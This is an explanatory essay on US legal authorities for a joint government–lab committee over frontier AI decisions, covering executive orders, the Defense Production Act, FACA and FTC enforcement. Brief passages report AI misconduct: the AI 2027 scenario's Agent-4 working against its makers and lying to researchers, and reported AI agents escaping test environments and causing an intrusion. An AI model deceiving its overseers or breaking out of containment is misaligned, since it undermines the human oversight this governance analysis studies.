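# Legal authority for a joint US government–lab committee over frontier AI decisions

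## What a joint committee would decide, and what "authority" means

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. These frontier labs mostly decide for themselves when to train a new model, who may use it and when to switch it off. Some writers expect the US government to want a share in those decisions. It could get one through a joint committee, on which federal officials and representatives of an AI company both vote on what the company does with its most advanced models. Whether such a vote has legal force depends on where the committee gets its power. The possible sources are executive orders, the Defense Production Act (DPA, a 1950 statute that lets the President steer private industry for national defense), procurement contracts, classification, export controls and new legislation. Congress wrote none of the existing statutes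 with such a committee in mind, so most of the argument is about how broadly each one can be read.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a joint committee in some detail. It is a forecast written as a month-by-month story, and it explicitly does not recommend the course it predicts. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which by October 2027 is two months ahead of its Chinese competitor. That month a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House responds by expanding the government's contract with OpenBrain to set up an "Oversight Committee" of several government employees and the company's leadership. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

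In *AI 2027*, the committee's first big decision is whether OpenBrain should stop all internal use of Agent-4. Worried researchers argue for stopping, while their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. Even after the vote to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the memory bank through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had communicated, so that they must write to one another in English. It shuts the model down only after researchers have caught it lying.

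In the notes to AI 2027, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors give the committee a thin legal basis. The Defense Department's original 2026 contract with OpenBrain is an "other transaction", a flexible federal agreement outside most ordinary procurement rules, and an amendment to that contract creates the committee. They are not at all confident that this is the most likely way to finance such a collaboration. They write that Congress and the courts do not stop OpenBrain because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

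In *AI 2027*, a month after the slowdown vote, the President uses the DPA to shut down, in effect, the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing US companies. He also uses it to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI-relevant computing power rises from 20% to 50%. According to the notes, this is legally possible because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff get places in the merged project. An earlier note describes the same plan as "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. The plan therefore depends much more on this bargain than on the DPA, and the notes don't claim that the statute alone would allow one company's rivals to be dismantled.

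After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It must approve every change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules, and its formal orders to the AI outrank those of any project leader. By 2028, its members are deciding how much help the AI may give each presidential candidate. The opposition candidate objects that the AI belongs under congressional control, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow.

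### Ten seats and four orders

Kokotajlo and colleagues never give the split of seats at the time of the 6–4 votes, or who voted which way. For legal purposes both matter, so it helps to fix them. Suppose a committee of five federal officials and five company representatives, deciding by simple majority, and suppose it votes 6–4 for each of these test orders:

- **Order A:** the company must stop using or releasing a model.
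- **Order B:** the company must give the government the model's weights, or access to them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it.
- **Order C:** a rival company must stop training, or give up computing power.
- **Order D:** everyone involved must keep the matter secret.

With five seats a side, any six votes include at least one official and one company executive. The majority could be all five officials and one executive, or all five executives and one official. The second majority looks harmless for order A, since a company may generally withdraw its own product anyway. For order C, it would mean that a company's executives supplied five of the six votes to close down a competitor, over the objection of four of the five officials. The Constitution restricts private delegation, the handing of government power to private persons, and this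 case would probably be among the hardest to defend under that restriction.

### What the committee's authority could mean

"Authority" here covers three questions that need separate answers: whether the committee may lawfully exist, whether its vote binds the company, and whether its vote binds anyone else.

Legal authority for the committee to exist is the easiest kind to secure. Officials meet with executives all the time, and nothing in principle prevents them from voting at those meetings. Some conditions apply, such as the charter, balance and openness rules that the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets for groups with outside members that advise the government. But a committee could satisfy every such condition and still produce only recommendations.

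The committee's vote binds the company only if someone turns it into an obligation. The company can do this itself by promising in a contract to carry out whatever the committee decides, which would give Orders A and B some force against it. If the company ignored the vote, the government's claim would be for breach of contract. The usual remedies are money or ending the contract, and neither would get a dangerous model switched off the same day.

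Outsiders are even harder to bind, because a contract binds only the people who sign it, and the rival in order C has signed nothing. Order D partly shares this problem, because an employee's confidentiality agreement with the company doesn't bind a journalist who receives the memo.

This limit matters because calls for government involvement are largely calls for rules that bind every company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs wanted Washington to step in after OpenAI's internal testing led to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts told the magazine that no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore wanted government-backed rules that apply to every company at the same time. A committee that rests on one company's contract cannot bind the others, however its members vote.

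### Consent, compulsion and the order of legal sources

The committee's power over a company can rest on consent or compulsion. If the company consents, the government needs no statute directed at it, and the arrangement covers only what the company agreed to in negotiation. To compel a company that refuses, the government needs a law.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies that trained very large models to report on their safety tests. President Trump's 2026 order, as described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, instead sets up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access, so a lab can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

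In practice the two kinds of power mix, because companies negotiate with the government's power over them in mind. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, reports that in a dispute with Anthropic that February, the Department of War (the Defense Department) threatened to use the DPA to force changes in the company's terms of service. The department eventually designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products. A company that gives in to such a threat has still signed the agreement, and a court in a later lawsuit would start from that signature. The value of a company's consent therefore depends partly on how credible the threat of compulsion was.

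When legal sources conflict, the higher one wins. The usual order is:

1. the Constitution
2. statutes, which Congress enacts
3. regulations, which agencies issue under statutes
4. executive orders, by which the President directs the executive branch
5. contracts

A contract that creates a joint committee cannot permit what a statute forbids. An executive order can give power over private companies only if it draws on a statute or on the President's own constitutional powers.

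In the middle of the ranking, the source of a document's power may matter more than its label, so an executive order that rests directly on a statute may override a regulation. For example, regulations under the DPA let a company refuse a rated order (a government order that it must otherwise accept and fill ahead of other business) in limited circumstances, such as when it does not make the product. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) notes that this exception is in the regulations and not in the statute, and concludes that the President could still require acceptance through an executive order based directly on the statute. The paper also cites a contrary view, that the statute may not cover goods a company does not ordinarily supply.

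Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's reporting rules lasted until January 2025, when his successor revoked the order.

### What existing law offers

Bullock and colleagues wrote their survey for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, in July 2024. They asked whether the government could build what they call "AI Oversight" without new legislation. By this they mean a system to track and license AI hardware, track and license the creation of frontier models, and license their spread. Their short answer is no, and they add that a licensing regime for a transformative technology should not normally come from the executive alone. The long answer is a deliberately over-inclusive list of statutes and programmes that might do part of the job. These are the entries that bear most on the four orders, with the survey's estimate of how likely the government was to use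 each for oversight:

| Authority | What it allows | Estimated likelihood of use, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title VII | Collecting information; approving voluntary industry agreements, with an antitrust defense | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| DPA, Title I | Putting some contracts first; allocating materials, services and facilities | Reasonably likely |
| DPA, Title III | Subsidies, purchases and loans | Reasonably likely |
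| Export Administration Regulations | Licences for exports of goods, software and data | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Economic sanctions in a declared emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
| Federal funding conditions | Terms attached to contracts, perhaps also to grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission powers | Action against unfair or deceptive practices; industry studies | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
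| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices, possibly servers, in a national emergency | Unlikely |
| Atomic Energy Act | Banning disclosure of nuclear-weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |

Bullock and colleagues call the first seven rows "particularly promising", though they are lukewarm about the Federal Trade Commission. They rank the last two rows lower, along with foreign-investment review, copyright, antitrust law and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons.

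"Promising" here refers to the survey's estimates of whether an administration would use a power. The survey gives no odds on whether that use would survive in court, because too much would depend on the details. Title I could in theory support order C, by steering scarce chips away from a company or by ordering the company to put other work first. The survey rates further use of Title I as reasonably likely in general, but it calls this particular use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. For order D, the list contains only one secrecy statute, which covers nuclear weapons.

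More fundamentally, Congress gave the main powers in the table to the President or to agencies, not to a joint committee. A 6–4 vote could at most influence how officials use powers they already hold. In the ten-seat example, the five company representatives have no public power.

The survey's date also matters, because it treats the 2023 reporting requirement as in force and describes the DPA when Congress had renewed it only until September 2025.

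### What other writers assume about the law

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes a single project under direct government control, built to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work). It takes no position on whether the government should create such a project. It proposes a board with binding power to approve or reject key steps, especially training new models and expanding what existing systems may do. Unlike a joint committee, the board would be made up of technical experts chosen for their ability to judge AI risk, and it would get its authority from an act of Congress.

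Hastings-Woodhouse is more tentative about how the government might centralize AI development. In a note, she suggests that the DPA, read literally, might let the government effectively ban frontier training outside its own project by taking up the computing power such training requires. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, sets the legal question aside altogether. The essay's working assumption is that once the stakes are high enough, a government can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers or take property. That may be right over a period of years. It is less help with a committee that has to act in a particular week, and it fits badly with *AI 2027*, where Congress is too slow to intervene. A Congress that is too slow to stop a committee is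 also too slow to give it new powers, which leaves the committee with existing law and whatever the companies will agree to.

The essay is more useful on how company and government might come to share control. In the scenario it describes, the government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, then the latest one, then a version retrained to remove the refusals its officials dislike. Senior researchers leave, investors become alarmed, and the government underwrites the lab's debts in return for board seats, among other things. Here too the government gets its votes by agreement, but the company has no alternatives left. jhallard expects the lab to have fallen behind the frontier by then. By the essay's estimate, a model obtained in the first step stops being the best available within a quarter, which bears directly on order B.

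## What a president can create by executive order

The President can use an executive order to tell five officials to sit on a committee with five company representatives, and to tell those officials how to vote. The company is outside that chain of command. If it refuses to cooperate and no statute applies, the President has only his constitutional powers. The leading case on the limits of those powers is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

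### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's test

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Steelworkers were hours away from a planned strike that Truman thought would endanger the supply of weapons. The order invoked the Constitution and the laws generally but named no particular statute. The mill owners obeyed under protest and sued. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

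Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He concluded that the President could not use his authority as Commander in Chief to take private property to keep production going, which Black considered a job for lawmakers. Two statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow seizures in labor disputes.

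Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorized the act.** The President's power is then at its greatest.
- **Congress has been silent.** The President has only his own powers, though some of these may overlap with those of Congress. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" and expected events to decide such cases more than theory.
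- **The act conflicts with what Congress wants**, whether Congress has said so or only implied it. The President's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group. The ten-seat example could fall into any of the groups, depending on the order's terms and the legal authority the President relies on.

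Suppose the committee votes 6–4 for order C, and the Secretary of Commerce then signs an allocation order under the DPA. Congress has authorized that order to the extent the DPA covers it, but its legal force comes from the Secretary's signature, not the committee's vote. The President could not easily give the DPA power to the committee itself. A statute from the early 1950s lets him delegate his statutory powers to department heads and Senate-confirmed officials, and company executives are neither.

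Suppose the committee votes for order A, the company refuses, and no statute covers the case. The President would have to argue that his responsibility for national security gives him enough authority. Truman made much the same argument during a war and lost. A brief order to stop an attack in progress, such as one by AI agents that had already broken into other companies' systems, would probably fare better than an open-ended ban on a model.

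Order B most resembles the steel seizure, because the government would be taking control of private property that it says it needs. The President's position would be weakest if he had skipped a procedure Congress set for acquiring such property, or if Congress had considered giving him the power and refused. A pending bill is weak evidence of what Congress wants, but the defeat of a bill to let the President take model weights would be the kind of evidence that counted in the 1952 steel case.

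None of this matters if the company agrees to the order, which helps explain why everything the White House set up in 2026 is voluntary.

### When outside members trigger FACA

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972, applies to almost any group that the President or an agency "established or utilized" to get advice or recommendations. Such a group has to meet several conditions:

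1. **Charter.** It may not meet until the government has filed a charter that sets out its purpose, duration and cost. The relevant committees of Congress get a copy.
2. **Balance.** Its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, and its advice must be free of improper influence from special interests.
3. **Openness.** The government must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and make the papers available. A federal official must approve the agenda and be present. The President or an agency head may close a meeting, with written reasons, for example to protect classified information or trade secrets.
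4. **Expiry.** It ends after two years unless someone renews it or a statute provides otherwise.
5. **Advice only.** Unless a statute or a presidential directive specifically provides otherwise, it may only advise. The President or a federal officer must decide what to do with the advice.

The ten-seat committee could easily meet FACA's charter requirement but would struggle to meet its balance requirement, because one company would hold half the seats while its rivals, customers and critics would hold none. Courts have disagreed about whether a judge can enforce the balance rule, so a breach might have few consequences. Much of the committee's business would qualify for closed sessions, but the charter and the notices would still reveal that the committee exists. FACA therefore fits badly with order D if the committee's existence is meant to be secret.

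Several exemptions from FACA could help. The act does not cover groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, or groups that the CIA or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. It also exempts groups used by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the Director determines that national security prevents them from complying. Congress separately exempted certain industry agreements under the DPA. A committee that the company formed itself, with officials as guests, might also fall outside FACA, because the Supreme Court read the word "utilized" in the act narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989).

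### *In re Cheney*: a vote or a veto

Whether a group qualifies for the all-federal exemption depends on who counts as a member. The federal appeals court in Washington answered that question in *In re Cheney* (2005). President George W. Bush had set up an energy policy group under Vice President Cheney, and all its formal members were federal officials. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club claimed that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice.

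The court ruled against them. It read FACA narrowly, because a broad reading would intrude on the President's ability to get confidential advice. Outsiders count as members only if the President has given them a vote or, in a group that works by consensus, a veto. Attending meetings and making persuasive arguments isn't enough.

Under this test, FACA clearly applies to the ten-seat example because the five company representatives have votes. The President could avoid FACA by making them non-voting guests and letting the five officials decide, but then the committee would not be a joint one because the companies would have no share in its decisions.

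The President could instead give the committee more power. The FACA regulations exempt groups that are mainly operational, meaning they make or carry out government decisions. To qualify, a committee needs specific authorization for those functions from a statute or a presidential directive. A directive cannot authorize more than the President could lawfully order himself, so orders A to C against an unwilling company would again face the limits set in the steel case. Giving the committee these functions would also make the executives' votes an exercise of government power, which raises the separate problems of appointment and private delegation.

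### Paying for a committee that Congress did not create

Congress also bars agencies from spending public funds on a commission, council, board or similar group unless the law authorizes it. Government lawyers have long read this rule to mean that general authority for the work can be enough, even if no statute creates the group. A separate exception for interagency groups lets agencies pay for work of common interest to them.

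Two further rules are stricter. For years, annual spending acts have barred agencies from jointly funding a committee unless a statute specifically approves it. Under a 1944 rule, an agency created by executive order generally cannot keep using other agencies' money after its first year unless Congress specifically funds or authorizes it. Renaming the agency does not give it another year if its duties stay much the same.

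These limits would barely affect a committee of ten people who already have salaries and meet once a week, but they would matter much more if the committee wanted its own staff, secure offices and enough computing power to test models independently of the company.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Like Truman's order, it relies on the Constitution and the laws in general, but it doesn't require developers to do anything. Its binding parts are instructions to officials. For example, it directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue "Binding Operational Directives", which apply to the civilian government's own computer systems.

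Officials had 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework for frontier models. The process measures how good models are at cyber operations and sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

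The order comes closest to creating a joint committee in its process for choosing trusted partners, where officials and a company decide together who gets a powerful model first. But the order provides no voting rule, and a company can leave the framework if it dislikes the choice.

The Federal Register text also contains a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as a source of licensing power, but they keep any such power they might have under a statute, and the President can amend the disclaimer at any time. Another clause prevents anyone from suing under the order itself, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision about its model would need to sue under some other law.

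The same order called for a cybersecurity clearinghouse in which companies and officials would coordinate the search for software flaws. By July the administration had set up a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities and avoid duplicated work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* described another partnership, due by October, in which frontier labs and national security agencies would share threat intelligence and test AI systems together.

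### How voluntary is the framework?

The White House presented the framework to leading AI companies on August 4 and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents from reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though one source said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies then review them in high-security environments, where the company's employees would have limited access.

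If that account is right, a participating company consents, one model at a time, to a mild version of order B, because the government gets access to the model. It may also consent to a small part of order A, because some of its own staff lose access for up to 30 days.

Critics doubt that the consent is entirely free. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Smaller labs and developers of open models worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether the government might use its review period under the June order to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

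These worries seem reasonable, but they are about commercial and political pressure. A lab that skipped the review might struggle to sell its model to cautious customers or lose goodwill in Washington, which could make refusal unrealistic for some companies.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House went from reviewing models to asking companies to police themselves. Six executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI). Hindustan Times listed them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman is OpenAI's president. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

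The Accord has four layers, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) set out for the law firm's clients:

- internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems by accident
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

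The committee in the last layer consists of the company's own directors. The government has no seat or vote on it, so the Accord's arrangement is nearly the opposite of a joint committee.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But it creates no legal duty, and its only reference to law is a suggestion that its measures might later become laws or regulations. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A presidential signature does not protect the companies from such suits, because only Congress can grant an exemption from antitrust law.

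At the same event, according to Hindustan Times, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he gave no names and did not explain how it would work. So far, its only real similarity to the ten-seat example is the number of seats. If company executives got votes on such a committee, *In re Cheney* would make them members for the purposes of FACA; otherwise, it would be an ordinary government body.

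### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", which may have replaced that idea. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Its members also include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, Hindustan Times reported.

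Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force had no statutory authority or budget. Its charter, which became public through the press, gives it 120 days and lets Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, extend that period or move the work to another agency, according to the Croatian outlet N1 in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The Force must report to Trump and Wiles on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. It must also consider existing statutes and possible steps by Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. One open question is whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, which implies that the Force cannot impose one.

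Two people outside the administration take part: Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) counts Sacks as part of the Force, Hindustan Times lists both as external participants, and N1 says they give advice. Under *In re Cheney*, these labels matter less than whether either has a vote or a veto. If they only advise, the Force is an all-federal group and FACA does not apply.

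If one of them did have a vote, Clayton might still invoke the national security exemption for groups that his intelligence office sets up or uses. This might not work, because the President created the Force and it reports to the White House.

At its first meeting, on October 15, the Force created committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* also mentions a working group on carrying out the Accord, led by Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027.

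The Force has no power of its own over companies, but its members have some through their regular jobs. MeriTalk reported that Kupor said the government would not just wait for companies to report on themselves, and that he pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. The Justice Department has since formed its own task force, announced on November 5. That group coordinates the department's AI cases and is its main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can still act only if a company has broken an existing law.

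On December 3, members of the Force met the Accord's signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

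This meeting is the closest thing to a joint committee that the government has publicly described. Officials and companies agreed on what the companies would do with their models. The White House reported the companies' commitments but did not report any votes. A company's ability to refuse a commitment does not give it a veto over advice to the President, so the meeting alone probably did not trigger the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

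As of December 2026, the powers of the four look like this:

| Body or document | Basis | Role of companies | Can it order a company to do something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Executive order, plus the company's agreement | Submit models; help choose trusted partners | No |
| White House Accord | Companies' pledges | Carry out their own controls | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and charter | Consulted | No, though its members can use the powers of their own offices |
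| Ten-member committee | A remark by Trump | Unknown | It does not yet exist |

### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

Clayton has said that any AI wrongdoing would be a matter for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department, according to CNA. The FTC is more likely to handle a broken pledge. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choices.

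A company can therefore be liable for breaking a promise it had no duty to make. Since the late 1990s the FTC has sued companies that broke their own privacy policies. It has also acted against firms that falsely claimed to belong to programmes for transferring personal data from Europe. Those cases are probably the closest precedent for the Accord, because the law prohibited false claims of membership even though joining was voluntary.

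Some parts of the Accord are specific enough to support an FTC deception case. For example, the FTC would have an ordinary case if a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had. Its case would be much weaker if the company missed a date that it only "will aim" to meet. The company could also argue that it made its promise to the President and not to consumers. The FTC might answer that the Accord, as Crowell & Moring quote it, is partly about building trust "with customers and the public".

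The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving people, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed its ability to recover money. It has occasionally gone further in settlements. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. That settlement was a version of order A, but it depended on how the company had obtained its data. The FTC would have no deception case against a lab that advertised a dangerous model honestly, and a signatory that openly withdrew from the Accord would not be misleading anyone about its future conduct.

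The FTC may have more influence through its investigations. Ferguson, who runs the agency, is a vice chair of the Force and leads its law enforcement committee. Stan reported that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. When Ferguson asks either company for a voluntary commitment, its lawyers know that his agency could bring a case against it.

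## Compelling a lab under the Defense Production Act

If a lab refused to take part in the voluntary arrangements of 2026, the government would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, during the Korean War, to get steel, aluminum and weapons parts to the military ahead of civilian buyers. Its compulsory powers are in Titles I and VII. Title III only offers companies money, which they can turn down.

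### Priority and allocation

Section 101, the core of Title I, gives the President a priority power and an allocation power. The priority power lets him make a company accept a defense contract, if he finds the company capable of the work, and perform it before its other contracts. The allocation power lets him decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, as far as he thinks national defense requires. Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, excludes employment contracts from the priority power. So even if the President orders a lab to deliver a service, he can't order its researchers to stay and build it.

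The Defense Department uses the priority power routinely, issuing about 300,000 rated orders a year by common estimates. Allocation is much rarer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, cites its use for aluminum and copper in the Korean War and for medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic. The pandemic example contradicts Bullock and colleagues' statement that no administration has used allocation since the Cold War. Rozenshtein seems to be right, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. Still, courts have had few chances to define the limits of the allocation power. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, describes its broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

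In 1953 Congress largely removed the civilian market from these powers. Under section 101(b), the President can control the "general distribution" of a material in that market only after making two findings:

- the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense
- the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship

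President Trump made these findings for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute's requirement is narrower, and an ordinary rated order needs no finding of scarcity.

It is less clear whether the President needs these findings to redirect computing power. Chips are plainly a material, but rented time on someone else's chips looks more like a service. Section 101(b) mentions only "material", while a neighboring provision on energy lists materials, services and facilities. A government lawyer could argue that Congress left services out of section 101(b) on purpose. A cloud company could answer that the Act defines materials to include services that go with their use, and that the 1953 amendment would mean little if officials could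 avoid it by renting computing time.

### One rated order, from issue to delivery

The President has delegated authority over most industrial goods and services to the Secretary of Commerce. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the department's rules for placing, accepting and filling rated orders. *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, a short guide for suppliers, explains that Commerce lets the Defense Department rate its own contracts.

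Suppose the Defense Department wants to use a lab's model, through the lab's normal online service, to find flaws in military software. The order would go through these steps:

1. **Approval.** A senior official determines in writing that the program behind the order is necessary or appropriate for national defense.
2. **Issue.** A contracting officer sends the order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the DPA rules apply. Most orders have a "DO" rating. A few programs of the highest national priority get "DX".
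3. **Answer.** The lab has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. In an emergency the deadline can be a matter of hours.
4. **Scheduling.** The lab fills DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before commercial ones. It has to postpone other customers only if it would otherwise miss the delivery date.
5. **Supply chain.** If the lab needs extra computing power for the job, it passes the rating on to its cloud provider, which must then put the lab's order first as well.
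6. **Delivery.** The lab provides the service at the price it charges for comparable work. If it's running late it must tell the government immediately, and Commerce can decide whose order comes first.

A lab that can't meet the delivery date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also refuse on several other grounds, as long as it treats its customers alike and Commerce has not directed otherwise. Three of them matter most here:

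- The buyer won't meet the lab's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The lab doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
- The lab makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The last ground could cover an unreleased model that a lab uses only for its own research. But all three grounds are weaker than they look, because Commerce can remove them and belongs to the same executive branch that placed the order.

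### Demands for information

Under section 705, the President can require reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony when he needs information to administer the Act, including for studies of what American industry can produce. The Act keeps most of what companies hand over confidential.

President Biden relied on this power in October 2023 for the AI reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. The rules applied to any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was probably more than any company had used at the time. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule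 when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

No company challenged the reporting rules in court, so they are more a political precedent than a legal one. Rozenshtein thinks they make it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all. But he considers using Title I an enormous escalation from those rules, and notes that Republicans criticized even the rules as overreach.

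The revocation did not change section 705, so a new order could require the reports again. The Super Intelligence Force is also considering a duty to report security breaches, and section 705 may be the best existing legal basis for it.

### Injunctions and penalties

If a company disobeys, the government can ask a federal court for an injunction under section 706. A willful violation of Title I is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000 or twice its gain from the offense.

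These fines are trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The injunction matters more, because a judge can impose fines that grow every day on a company that ignores it. Executives also risk prison.

A lab would therefore probably obey and immediately sue. Rozenshtein, citing Charlie Bullock, expects the lab to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The steel companies also complied under protest in 1952.

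This sequence matters more for order B than for order A. A lab that won in court against order A could switch its model back on. Under order B, the government would already have the weights by then, and a judge could order the government to delete them but could not easily check that no copy remained.

### The liability shield

A company that puts a government order first may have to break a contract with someone else. Section 707 protects it from damages and penalties that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In return, the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* bars the company from charging more for rated orders than for comparable ones or imposing different terms on them.

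Courts have both extended and limited section 707's protection. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied it to the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which had delayed airline deliveries after informal government requests during the Vietnam War. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated contracts wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling with veterans. The Supreme Court ruled against them because section 707 gives a company a defense against claims but doesn't require the government to reimburse it.

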